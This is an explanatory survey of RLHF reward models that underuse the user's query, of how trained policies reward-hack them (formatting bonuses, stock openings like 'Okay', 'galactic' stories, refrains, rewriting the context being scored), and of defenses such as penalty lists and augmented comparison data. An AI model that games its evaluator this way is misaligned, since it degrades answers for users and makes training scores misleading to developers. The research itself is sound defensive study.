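# Reward models that condition on the user's query, and how a trained model can game them by shifting what counts as a good answer

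## How a reward model scores an answer to a particular query

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a request and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. AI companies use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the reward model learns from people's choices between answers. The language model being trained is the *policy*. The *query* is the user's request, and the *prompt* is everything the policy receives before it answers: the query, any instructions from the operator, and the earlier turns of the conversation.

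"Lower the egg into boiling water, take it out after ten minutes and cool it under the tap" is a very good answer for someone who asked how to hard-boil an egg, a bad one for someone who wanted a runny yolk, and a useless one for someone who asked for the capital of Peru. The score therefore has to be a function $r(x, y)$ of both the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. The *standard* for a prompt is what the reward model counts as a good answer to it. This standard should change with the query, and problems arise when it hardly does or when the policy can change it.

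### Learning the score from comparisons

Nobody knows how to write $r(x, y)$ as a formula, so developers fit it to comparisons. A labeler sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a language model. Many current datasets therefore contain choices made by language models.

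The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It sets the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 1.6 points gives 83 percent. Training then minimizes, over all the comparisons,

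$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the labeler chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. A lead of 1.6 in the right direction costs 0.18; the same lead in the wrong direction costs 1.78. Only the difference between the two scores enters, so training never fixes a prompt-dependent offset, an amount added equally to the scores of all answers to one prompt.

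This loss pushes the model to use the query only if the data contain pairs of answers whose ranking changes with the query. Suppose the data compare the ten-minute answer with a six-minute answer twice, once under the hard-boiled query, where ten minutes wins, and once under the runny-yolk query, where it loses. A scorer that ignores $x$ has the same difference $d$ for both comparisons. Its total loss, $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$, is smallest at $d = 0$, where it gives each answer an even chance of winning and each comparison adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. Only a scorer that uses the query can do better. But if the better answer in a pair would also win under most other queries, because it is clearer or simply longer, a scorer that ignores $x$ does just as well.

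A reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer, called the head, added. The developer joins the prompt and the answer into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model computes a vector called the hidden state, which depends on that token and all the tokens before it. The head multiplies the last token's hidden state by learned weights and adds up the results to get one number, the score. Programmers call this arrangement a sequence classifier. Because the last token comes after the whole prompt and answer, its hidden state can carry information about how well the answer fits the prompt, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

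### Judges and rubrics

Instead of using a fitted score, a developer can ask a language model in words which answer is better. A model used this way is called an *LLM judge*. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions for one, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. They tell the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and a few other qualities, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The user's question and the two answers follow the instructions. The judge has to work out from each question what counts as a good answer.

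A *rubric* is a list of criteria, written beforehand, that a judge uses to grade an answer. Developers often have a separate rubric written for each query. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on mysteries of the ancient world. The first two of the ten criteria require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and would be useless for grading almost any other request. Later criteria require clear organization and informative language, which would suit nearly any request. So even a rubric written for one query may in good part reward qualities that would score well on any query.

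The term *evaluator* covers both reward models and LLM judges. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers now mostly use that check instead, because it holds up under much longer training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping preference-trained reward models in open-ended work such as counseling and fiction. Their reason is that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and much of what people prefer is hard to write down.

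### How the score trains the policy

The simplest way to use an evaluator is *best-of-n*. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of answers the user receives without changing the policy's weights. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new probability of an answer and the old one, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.6 for four answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

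Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves and can move the policy much further. Developers therefore often subtract a *KL penalty* from the score, so that the policy maximizes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the leash. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. An answer that scores 1.6 points above another gains on it by a factor of about 5 when $\beta = 1$, and of about 25 when $\beta = 0.5$.

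A common training algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g.$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The table below shows a group of four answers, with invented scores, to the query "How do I boil an egg so that the yolk stays runny?" The last two columns show the same group under a reward model that adds two points for headings and bullet points, whatever the query.

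| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward with formatting bonus | Advantage with formatting bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, then cold water | 2.0 | +1.3 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| Ten minutes, then cold water | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Six minutes, inside a long formatted guide to eggs | 1.4 | +0.7 | 3.4 | +2.2 |
| A refusal, on grounds of hot water | −1.0 | −1.7 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Group mean | 0.7 | | 1.2 | |

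Training reinforces the plain correct answer most in the first case and the padded guide most in the second. It will keep favoring the padded guide on later queries, because the bonus does not depend on $x$. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Baldo and colleagues leave out. Lambert explains that this division gives extra weight to prompts whose answers all get nearly the same score.

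### Reward hacking

The padded guide is a small case of *reward hacking*, for which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under the proxy, the reward used in training, and $J_2(\pi)$ what it earns under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

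$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

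That safety disappears once policies may also act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every learned reward model fails this test. However, a pair counts as hackable if a harmful step exists, whether or not training will take it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), find that definition too restrictive for this reason. Theirs starts from a reasonable proxy, meaning one that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, and sets a threshold. Hacking has occurred when the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same inequality to define the outcome that its method must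 provably rule out. Experimenters tend to use a looser definition than either, under which hacking occurs when the optimized score rises while the quality it stands for stays level or falls. A policy that improves and then loses half its gains is hacking in this sense, but not under *Correlated Proxies*, because it still beats its starting point.

### Overoptimization against a gold judge

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked the decline in quality with a reward model instead. This model, the *gold judge*, had 6 billion parameters and served as a stronger evaluator that stands in for true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized the policy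 only against the proxies.

The gold score first rose along with the proxy score, then turned and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate constants for the two methods (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and past $d = \alpha/\beta$ the user would have been better off with no optimization at all. They settled on it from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$, where it held. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, that is, a later and gentler decline. The KL penalty was a disappointment: at any given distance from the initial policy it left the gold score where it was, so its effect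 amounted to stopping early, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

They attribute the downturn to optimization pushing the policy's answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. They did not expect their experiments to capture a policy actively manipulating its evaluator, because the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

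Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and tests it with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Letting the divergence grow much beyond $\log M$ adds risk without raising the achievable gain. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that gain by only about 40 percent. In the experiments, $\log M$ fits the smallest proxy almost as well as its square root, but the square root fits the two larger proxies better.

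Their theory also assumes that every possible answer has one fixed quality and that a prompt only determines which answers are admissible, each with probability $p$. The quantity that limits the gain is then $pM$, roughly the share of the data that bears on the prompt. This simplification is useful, but it makes the ranking among admissible answers the same for every prompt. For example, if a short correct explanation and a long one are both admissible, they must be ranked in the same order for a cook in a hurry as for a curious cook.

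The same rise and fall occurs in current training runs. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on a reward model alone, once for counseling and once for fiction, and measured quality with an outside benchmark. The reward model's score climbed throughout both runs, but the counseling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the fiction score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. They then retrained the counseling reward model with about 15,000 more comparisons aimed at the tricks the policy had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, and the next policy's benchmark score rose and fell in the same way, mostly through new tricks. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward model measures quality when a policy optimizes against it.

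### Two ways for the query to drop out

By the end of the fiction run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. This is what we would expect if $r(x,y)$ were mostly a function $g(y)$ of the story, with a small correction for the prompt. But the run does not prove that the reward model was ignoring the query, because Baldo and colleagues did not rescore the stories with their prompts swapped. When a reward model underuses the query, the policy can use a single trick to raise its reward on every prompt.

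An evaluator that makes full use of its context can fail in another way. It computes $r(c, y)$, where $c$ is whatever text it receives as the context of the answer $y$, and the policy often writes some of that text. Baldo and colleagues also ran a multi-turn version of the counseling task, in which the reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far. By the fourth reply, the policy had written part of that conversation. An LLM judge receives the question and the answer in one stretch of text, so a sentence in the answer that restates the question appears near the real question. The policy can then raise its score by writing a better $y$ for the given $c$, or by changing $c$ so that the $y$ it would have written anyway counts as good, and both enter the advantage formula in the same way.

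## Reward models that barely use the query

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces reward models' weak use of the query to the fact that, in a typical preference dataset, a given pair of answers appears under only one query. A scorer $g(y)$ that ignores the query can then push the loss almost to zero by giving +2.5 to every chosen answer and −2.5 to every rejected one, so that each comparison adds only about 0.007 to the loss. An exception is a pair that appears under two queries with opposite rankings, such as two egg recipes that trade places when the query changes from hard-boiled to runny.

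A reward model can fit most of its training preferences without using the query or memorizing the answers, because traits such as length and formatting often separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Training needn't produce such a model, since relevance to the query also separates good answers from bad ones, so we need experiments to tell how much real reward models use the query.

### Swapping the prompt

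The most direct experiment keeps the two answers and changes the prompt. Mao and colleagues ran it on QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model, using comparisons from two of the datasets it was trained on. For each comparison, they computed the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, first under the real prompt and then under prompts drawn at random from the dataset. The gaps stayed centered on their original values. They published this result only as curves and did not give a number for how far the gaps moved.

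Under a swapped prompt, both answers are usually irrelevant. If the scores depended mostly on how well an answer fits its prompt, both scores should drop to about the same low level, closing the gap between them. The gap didn't close, so most of it came from the answers themselves. This can be reasonable, because one answer may be true and the other false. The result covers only one reward model.

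Swapping the prompt can change the scores of two answers even if the gap between them stays the same. Suppose a swapped prompt takes five points off both answers. Such a reward model would give lower scores to off-topic answers, yet it would still rank these two by qualities that have nothing to do with the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, include a test that rescores an answer under wrong prompts and records how far its own score falls. The same reward model could appear to use the prompt on their test but not on the test of Mao and colleagues.

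Random prompts also leave out the most important case, a prompt for which the other answer should score higher. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 sets of such cases. Each set has four answers to one task in different styles, and four queries, each best suited to a different answer. In a set about armed robbery, one query asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordy one. A scorer that ignores the prompt ranks the four answers the same way every time, so it gets exactly 50 percent of the pairs right and picks the best of the four 25 percent of the time.

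The best results among 24 evaluators were 70 percent of pairs and 49 percent of best-of-four choices judged correctly. Current reward models evidently use the query, but far from fully. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, because language models wrote both the queries and the answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the sets. But the queries are written to make the wanted style clear, and real use should be harder because users often leave the style to be guessed.

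### Splitting the score in two

To measure how much of a gap comes from the answers alone, Mao and colleagues write the score as a sum, $r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$. The first term is the *prompt-related reward*, which depends on how the answer fits the prompt. The second is the *prompt-free reward*, which stays the same whatever the prompt. Only differences between scores matter for preferences, so they split the gap $\Delta r(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ in the same way. Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free gap as the preference that the reward model would show if the prompt were unknown. They define it as the number $\Delta r_2$ for which

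$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where the average runs over the prompts that could have led to this pair of answers. In other words, subtract the same number from the gap under every prompt until each answer has, on average, an even chance of winning. Whatever is left under a particular prompt is the prompt-related gap. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a computer can find the solution by halving an interval again and again.

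In the egg example, $y_1$ is the ten-minute answer, $y_2$ is the six-minute answer, and the only two prompts are the hard-boiled and runny-yolk queries, which are equally likely. If the ten-minute answer leads by 3 points under the hard-boiled query and by 1 point under the runny-yolk query, the condition becomes $\sigma(3 - \Delta r_2) + \sigma(1 - \Delta r_2) = 1$. Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the solution is $\Delta r_2 = 2$. The ten-minute answer therefore has a 2-point lead that doesn't depend on the query. The query adds or subtracts only 1 point, so the ten-minute answer still ranks first when someone wants a runny yolk. The table compares this reward model with one that ranks the answers correctly under both queries.

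| Reward model | Gap, hard-boiled query | Gap, runny-yolk query | Prompt-free gap, equal weights | Prompt-free gap, 90% weight on hard-boiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underuses the query | +3.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +2.8 |
| Uses the query | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +1.8 |

With two equally likely prompts, the prompt-free gap is the midpoint of the two gaps. In general, though, averaging the gaps can mislead, so Mao and colleagues average the chances of winning instead. In their example, one answer leads by a million points under 0.1 percent of prompts and trails by one point under the other 99.9 percent. Its average lead is about 1,000 points. The condition above gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, which is sensible because the answer trails under almost every prompt.

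The prompt-free gap depends heavily on the weights given to the prompts. For most datasets nobody can calculate how likely each prompt was to produce the pair, so Mao and colleagues give a fixed weight $p$ to the real prompt and divide the rest among other prompts from the dataset. In the last column of the table, the hard-boiled query is the real prompt and $p$ is 0.9. Even the reward model that ranks everything correctly now has a prompt-free gap of 1.8. At $p = 1$ the entire gap counts as prompt-free, which they present as a deliberately pessimistic estimate. The measure is therefore better for comparing pairs under the same weights than for stating how much of a score ignores the prompt. Mao and colleagues use it to compare pairs when choosing which ones to train on. They don't use the prompt-related part as a score, because a real reward model may not be a sum of two such terms.

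They also trained small reward models (1 billion parameters) on two deliberately skewed datasets. In one, the chosen answer was the longer one in 80 percent of pairs. With ordinary training, the models quickly developed a preference for longer answers regardless of the prompt, which worked against the chosen answer in the other 20 percent.

For the other dataset, they added altered copies of existing comparisons. If labelers had chosen the longer answer, the copy's prompt included a request for the shortest possible response, and the shorter answer was labeled the winner. If labelers had chosen the shorter answer, the request was for a long response instead. A scorer that ignores the prompt can't fit both versions, so this data should teach a reward model to use the prompt. But ordinary training still produced a mostly prompt-free reward gap, which favored the answers labelers had originally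 rejected. The resulting model averaged 46.4 percent on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, against 52.0 percent for one trained only on the original comparisons. Teaching a reward model to use the prompt requires pairs whose ranking changes with the prompt, but in this case those pairs weren't enough.

### Math problems with the question removed

An answer can also contain so much of the question that an evaluator hardly needs to see the question itself. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this with reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions marked right or wrong rather than from preferences, and estimate the probability that a solution is correct. An *outcome* reward model judges the solution as a whole, while a *process* reward model judges each step.

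Xu and colleagues had a language model write several solutions to each problem and let the reward model pick one. They repeated the selection with the question deleted, then with it replaced by one from a different problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four math benchmarks.

| Solutions written by | Reward model | No selection | Real question | No question | Wrong question |
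|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Process, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Process, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Outcome, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Process, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues emphasize how little accuracy drops when the question is removed, for instance from 66.5 to 66.1. But selecting solutions with the reward model had added only 2.1 points, so the share of that gain that remains is a better measure. Without the question, the four reward models keep between 71 and 93 percent of it. Deleting the second half of each solution lowers accuracy much more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then reaches only 64.6, barely better than with no selection.

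Supplying the wrong question removes at least half of the gain in every row, and with the Llama solutions it turns the gain into a loss. Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this changed the scores more than deleting or exchanging the question did. A reward model that did not use the question would have given the same scores throughout, so these models do compare the question with the solution when both are present. When the question is missing, the solution alone is usually enough, probably because a written solution repeats the numbers and the goal of the problem, and because many errors show up as contradictions within it.

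Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models check consistency rather than understand the problem. The experiment does not settle how the reward models would score a flawless solution to a slightly different problem, because random samples from a language model trying to solve the real problem will seldom include one.

### A bonus for one format

Bradley-Terry training doesn't constrain the prompt-dependent offset, which is harmless if the offset depends only on the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it often doesn't. Suppose every answer collected for "write an academic paper on theme A" is an academic paper, and every answer for "write a brief on theme B" is a brief. Adding ten points to every paper's score leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss only compares papers with other papers.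 The reward model computes its score from the prompt and the answer together, so it may learn to give the ten points to answers that look like academic papers instead of answers to prompts that request one.

The problem appears only when the policy, asked for a brief on theme B, writes an academic paper on theme B, a combination that never occurred in the training data. If the paper's content is about as good as the brief's, the paper scores higher because of its bonus. Wang and colleagues call this *prompt-template bias*. In effect, the reward model rewards a format regardless of the prompt, and this can happen even if no labeler prefers one format to another.

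Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 prompt-answer pairs in 20 formats and found that it gave tech articles much higher scores on average than other formats. They then asked it to rank five texts for a user who wanted an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A tech article came first with −3.01, the advertisement came second with −3.15, and a poem came last with −8.50. The article's lead of 0.14 corresponds to a 53 percent chance of beating the advertisement. In another example, where the user wanted a journal entry about stargazing, the same model put the tech article last. The first example shows that the bias can change a ranking, but they don't report how often the wrong format wins.

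The proposed remedy adds a second head to the reward model, at the last token of the prompt, which learns to predict the average score of the answers to that prompt. Its output is subtracted from the score during reinforcement learning. With this change, the advertisement moves up to first place, at −4.19 against −5.76 for the article. The subtraction can't have changed the ranking, because the second head's output depends only on the prompt and is the same for every answer. Adding the head must also have changed how the reward model itself trained. The method alone cut the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.7 to 74.0 percent, and the resulting policy scored slightly lower on MT-Bench than one trained without it (2.98 against 3.09 out of 10). Combined with a correction for length, the method raised the policy's score to 3.67.

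Removing offsets can also make reward models worse at picking training data from many prompts at once. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. They then kept the top 30 percent of a pool of answers that people had rated for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. With all six main reward models they tested, the selected answers were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful than those selected using the original scores, because the offsets had carried information about which prompts had good answers.

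### What optimization does with a prompt-free reward

Suppose a trick adds $\delta$ points to any answer's reward, whatever the prompt. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds that an answer contains the trick grow by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ on every prompt. With $\delta/\beta = 5$, a trick that appeared in 1 percent of answers before training appears in 60 percent afterward. A feature that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can't spread like this, because training discourages it where it hurts.

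Baldo and colleagues observed growth of about this size in their two runs on a reward model alone. In the counseling run, where the policy wrote a single reply to each conversation, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. The fiction run converged similarly on its "galactic" stories. Late in the counseling run, a typical reply opened with "Okay", restated at length what the patient had said, and closed with a question that offered two options. One such reply, to a patient who said that praying was all they could do, ended by asking whether they wanted to talk about something else or keep going.

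The score for natural, unformulaic language fell the most of the counseling benchmark's five parts, from 3.29 at the best point to 2.52 over the last quarter of training. Clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54, so most of the lost quality was the repetition itself.

We would expect a trick to spread across all prompts if the reward model barely uses the query, but the spread doesn't prove that it does. Every prompt in that run was a counseling conversation, and "Okay" is a natural way to begin a reply to almost any patient. A reward model that used the query fully could correctly give this opening a small bonus each time. The harm comes from repeating the opening across conversations, which a reward model can't detect when it scores one reply on its own.

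The galactic stories are harder to justify, because their prompts asked for different things. Even so, a habit can spread without being rewarded directly. The fiction prompts came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and the share of the policy's reasoning texts that named this forum grew from 1 to 59 percent, although the reward model never scored the reasoning. It would help to take two stories written for the same prompt, one galactic and one not, and check whether the galactic one still scores higher under prompts that call for something else.

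### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' countermeasure, Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and subtracts penalties for tricks as they appear. At training step $t$, an answer earns

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, n_t(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $n_t$ counts how many penalties on the current list apply to the answer. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a trick remains profitable only if it adds more than half a point.

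Every five steps, a large language model receives 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the answers that training is about to reinforce and describes each one in a sentence or two as a possible penalty. A new penalty must not overlap with an existing one and needs evidence from at least two prompts, which favors finding tricks that work on more than one prompt. At most one penalty is added to the list at a time. A smaller language model then checks every answer in training against the whole list. A penalty is removed once no sampled answer triggers it.

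The counseling run produced 20 penalties, including ones for stacking several questions in one reply and for casual filler before a question. The fiction run produced 15, including one for stories that inflate everything to a cosmic scale and one for stories that repeat a line of the prompt as a refrain. The refrain is different for every prompt, so a reward for it must depend at least partly on the prompt. The reward model plausibly treats words shared with the prompt as a sign of relevance.

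| Training reward | Counseling, best score | Counseling, step 200 | Fiction, best score | Fiction, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The policies trained with penalties earned lower scores from the reward model and higher scores on both benchmarks. Their benchmark scores still fell a little after peaking, but finished above the peak of the runs without penalties. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks, so it might have favored answers that avoided the flaws it had listed. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models regrade the counseling conversations. The advantage from penalties over the last quarter of training was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these graders, against 0.45 with GLM 5.2. The paper reports no such check for fiction.

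The method can only respond to tricks that have spread far enough to appear in a sample. "Okay" spread just as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty for it was on the list. Rare tricks disappeared within a few steps of being penalized. The most common ones persisted at a low rate to the end of training, and their penalties had to stay because the reward model had not changed.

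## Training reward models to use the query

Penalties applied during training don't correct the reward model's faults. Several groups have tried to correct them by adding new comparisons to the reward model's training data, selecting existing comparisons more carefully, or adding a term to the loss. Another approach replaces the trained reward model with a small language model that guesses the query from the answer.

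### Borrowing answers from other queries

In ordinary comparison data, both answers address the query, so there are no examples of how labelers rate a polished answer to the wrong question. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem with a causal graph in which a labeler's choice has two possible causes. One is a contextual signal, which depends on the query and both answers, and the other is an artifact, such as length or bold type, which depends only on the answers. If the answer that fits the query better also has more of the artifact in every pair, ordinary training can't separate the two causes.

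For each query, their remedy, robust reward model training (RRM), borrows the chosen and rejected answers from two other comparisons, drawn at random, which makes six answers in all. Any answer written for the query, even the rejected one, is labeled better than a borrowed answer, and two borrowed answers are labeled a tie. Six answers form 15 pairs, so every original comparison yields 14 new ones. The table shows three of the 15 for the runny-yolk query, with answers borrowed from a comparison about the capital of Peru.

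| Answer A | Answer B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Boil for six minutes, as a bulleted guide | Boil for ten minutes, in one sentence | A wins (the labeler's choice) |
| Boil for ten minutes, in one sentence | Lima, as a bulleted profile of the city | A wins |
| Lima, as a bulleted profile of the city | Cusco, in one word | Tie |

From the first row alone, a reward model could learn that bullet points win. The second row contradicts this, and the third makes it costly. The loss for a tie is

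$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)\big],$$

where $d$ is A's lead over B. It rises from 0.69 at $d = 0$ to 1.13 if the bullet points are worth two points.

Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 comparisons. Most of the new pairs are easy, so they ran a reward model trained the usual way on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million training examples, including the original comparisons. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent, but accuracy on its reasoning section fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent.

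They then used the reward model to pick pairs of better and worse answers, and trained policies directly on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent. But ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3 percent, so most of the gain could come from removing the length artifact alone. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate by less than a point.

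Liu and colleagues got cleaner evidence by planting an artifact. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data. They later added it at random to candidate answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or of 64. The RRM version picked answers with the phrase less often. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which compares several defenses, also reports that borrowing answers is effective.

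A reward model can fit all 14 new labels perfectly while using the query only to check the topic. For example, it could give zero to any off-topic answer and ten points to any on-topic answer, plus a bonus for bullet points. A policy that stays on topic and uses bullet points would still collect the bonus on every query. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the augmented data remove the artifact's influence, but it doesn't exclude this case, because a bonus that only on-topic answers receive depends on the query and so counts as contextual signal. The labels also make topical relevance decisive, and repeating words from the query is an easy way to look relevant. Baldo and colleagues had to penalize one such trick, the use of refrains in stories.

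### Changing one quality at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add pairs of answers that are both on topic but differ in quality. Their method, CROME, uses a large language model to list the qualities that should determine how good an answer to a query is, such as accuracy or completeness. The model then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing the rest of the answer as little as possible.

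One answer to the runny-yolk query is "Lower the egg into boiling water, take it out after six minutes and cool it under the tap". The language model makes this answer less accurate by changing six minutes to ten. The original is labeled as the better of the two, and since they have the same length and format, the reward model has to use the timing to tell them apart. Each such pair also appears under an unrelated query, such as the one about Peru, where it is labeled a tie. Nobody has to list the artifacts in advance, which is an advantage because nobody knows them all.

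Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the rewriting and kept the pairs that an ordinary reward model misranked or ranked with low confidence. Accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2 percent with ordinary training, 82.5 with RRM and 87.8 with CROME. CROME's largest gain over RRM was in safety, from 74.7 to 87.1. CROME also did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, which paraphrases the test items or adds clutter without changing their meaning. When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated CROME's choice above RRM's in 45 percent of cases and below it in 22 percent, with ties in the rest.

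Every version of CROME with ties did better than one without them. Ties under unrelated queries gave the best result on RewardBench. Ties of a different kind did best on reWordBench. For these, the language model rewrote the rejected answer until its content matched the chosen one, and the two were then tied under their real query. This variant addresses the loophole in RRM, since both answers are on topic and their difference in style earns no reward. Srivastava and colleagues still prefer unrelated queries for the main method, because a rewrite never matches the content exactly.

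CROME does not generate the same two answers under the hard-boiled query with the ranking reversed, which would be the best test of the egg example. A reward model can fit both the degraded pair and the tie by always ranking six minutes above ten and otherwise checking only the topic. A policy could also exploit the language model's biases. Anything the language model wrongly lists as a quality becomes something for the policy to maximize. The language model's phrasing also appears in every upgraded answer, and those answers are always preferred. The degraded answers contain the same phrasing and are rejected, which should cancel some of this effect.

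### Choosing which comparisons to learn from

Mao and colleagues keep the original comparisons but choose which ones the reward model learns from at each update. For every pair, they compute the prompt-free gap, which is the part of the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one that doesn't depend on the query. They use pairs with a small or negative gap in the next update and return the rest to the pool.

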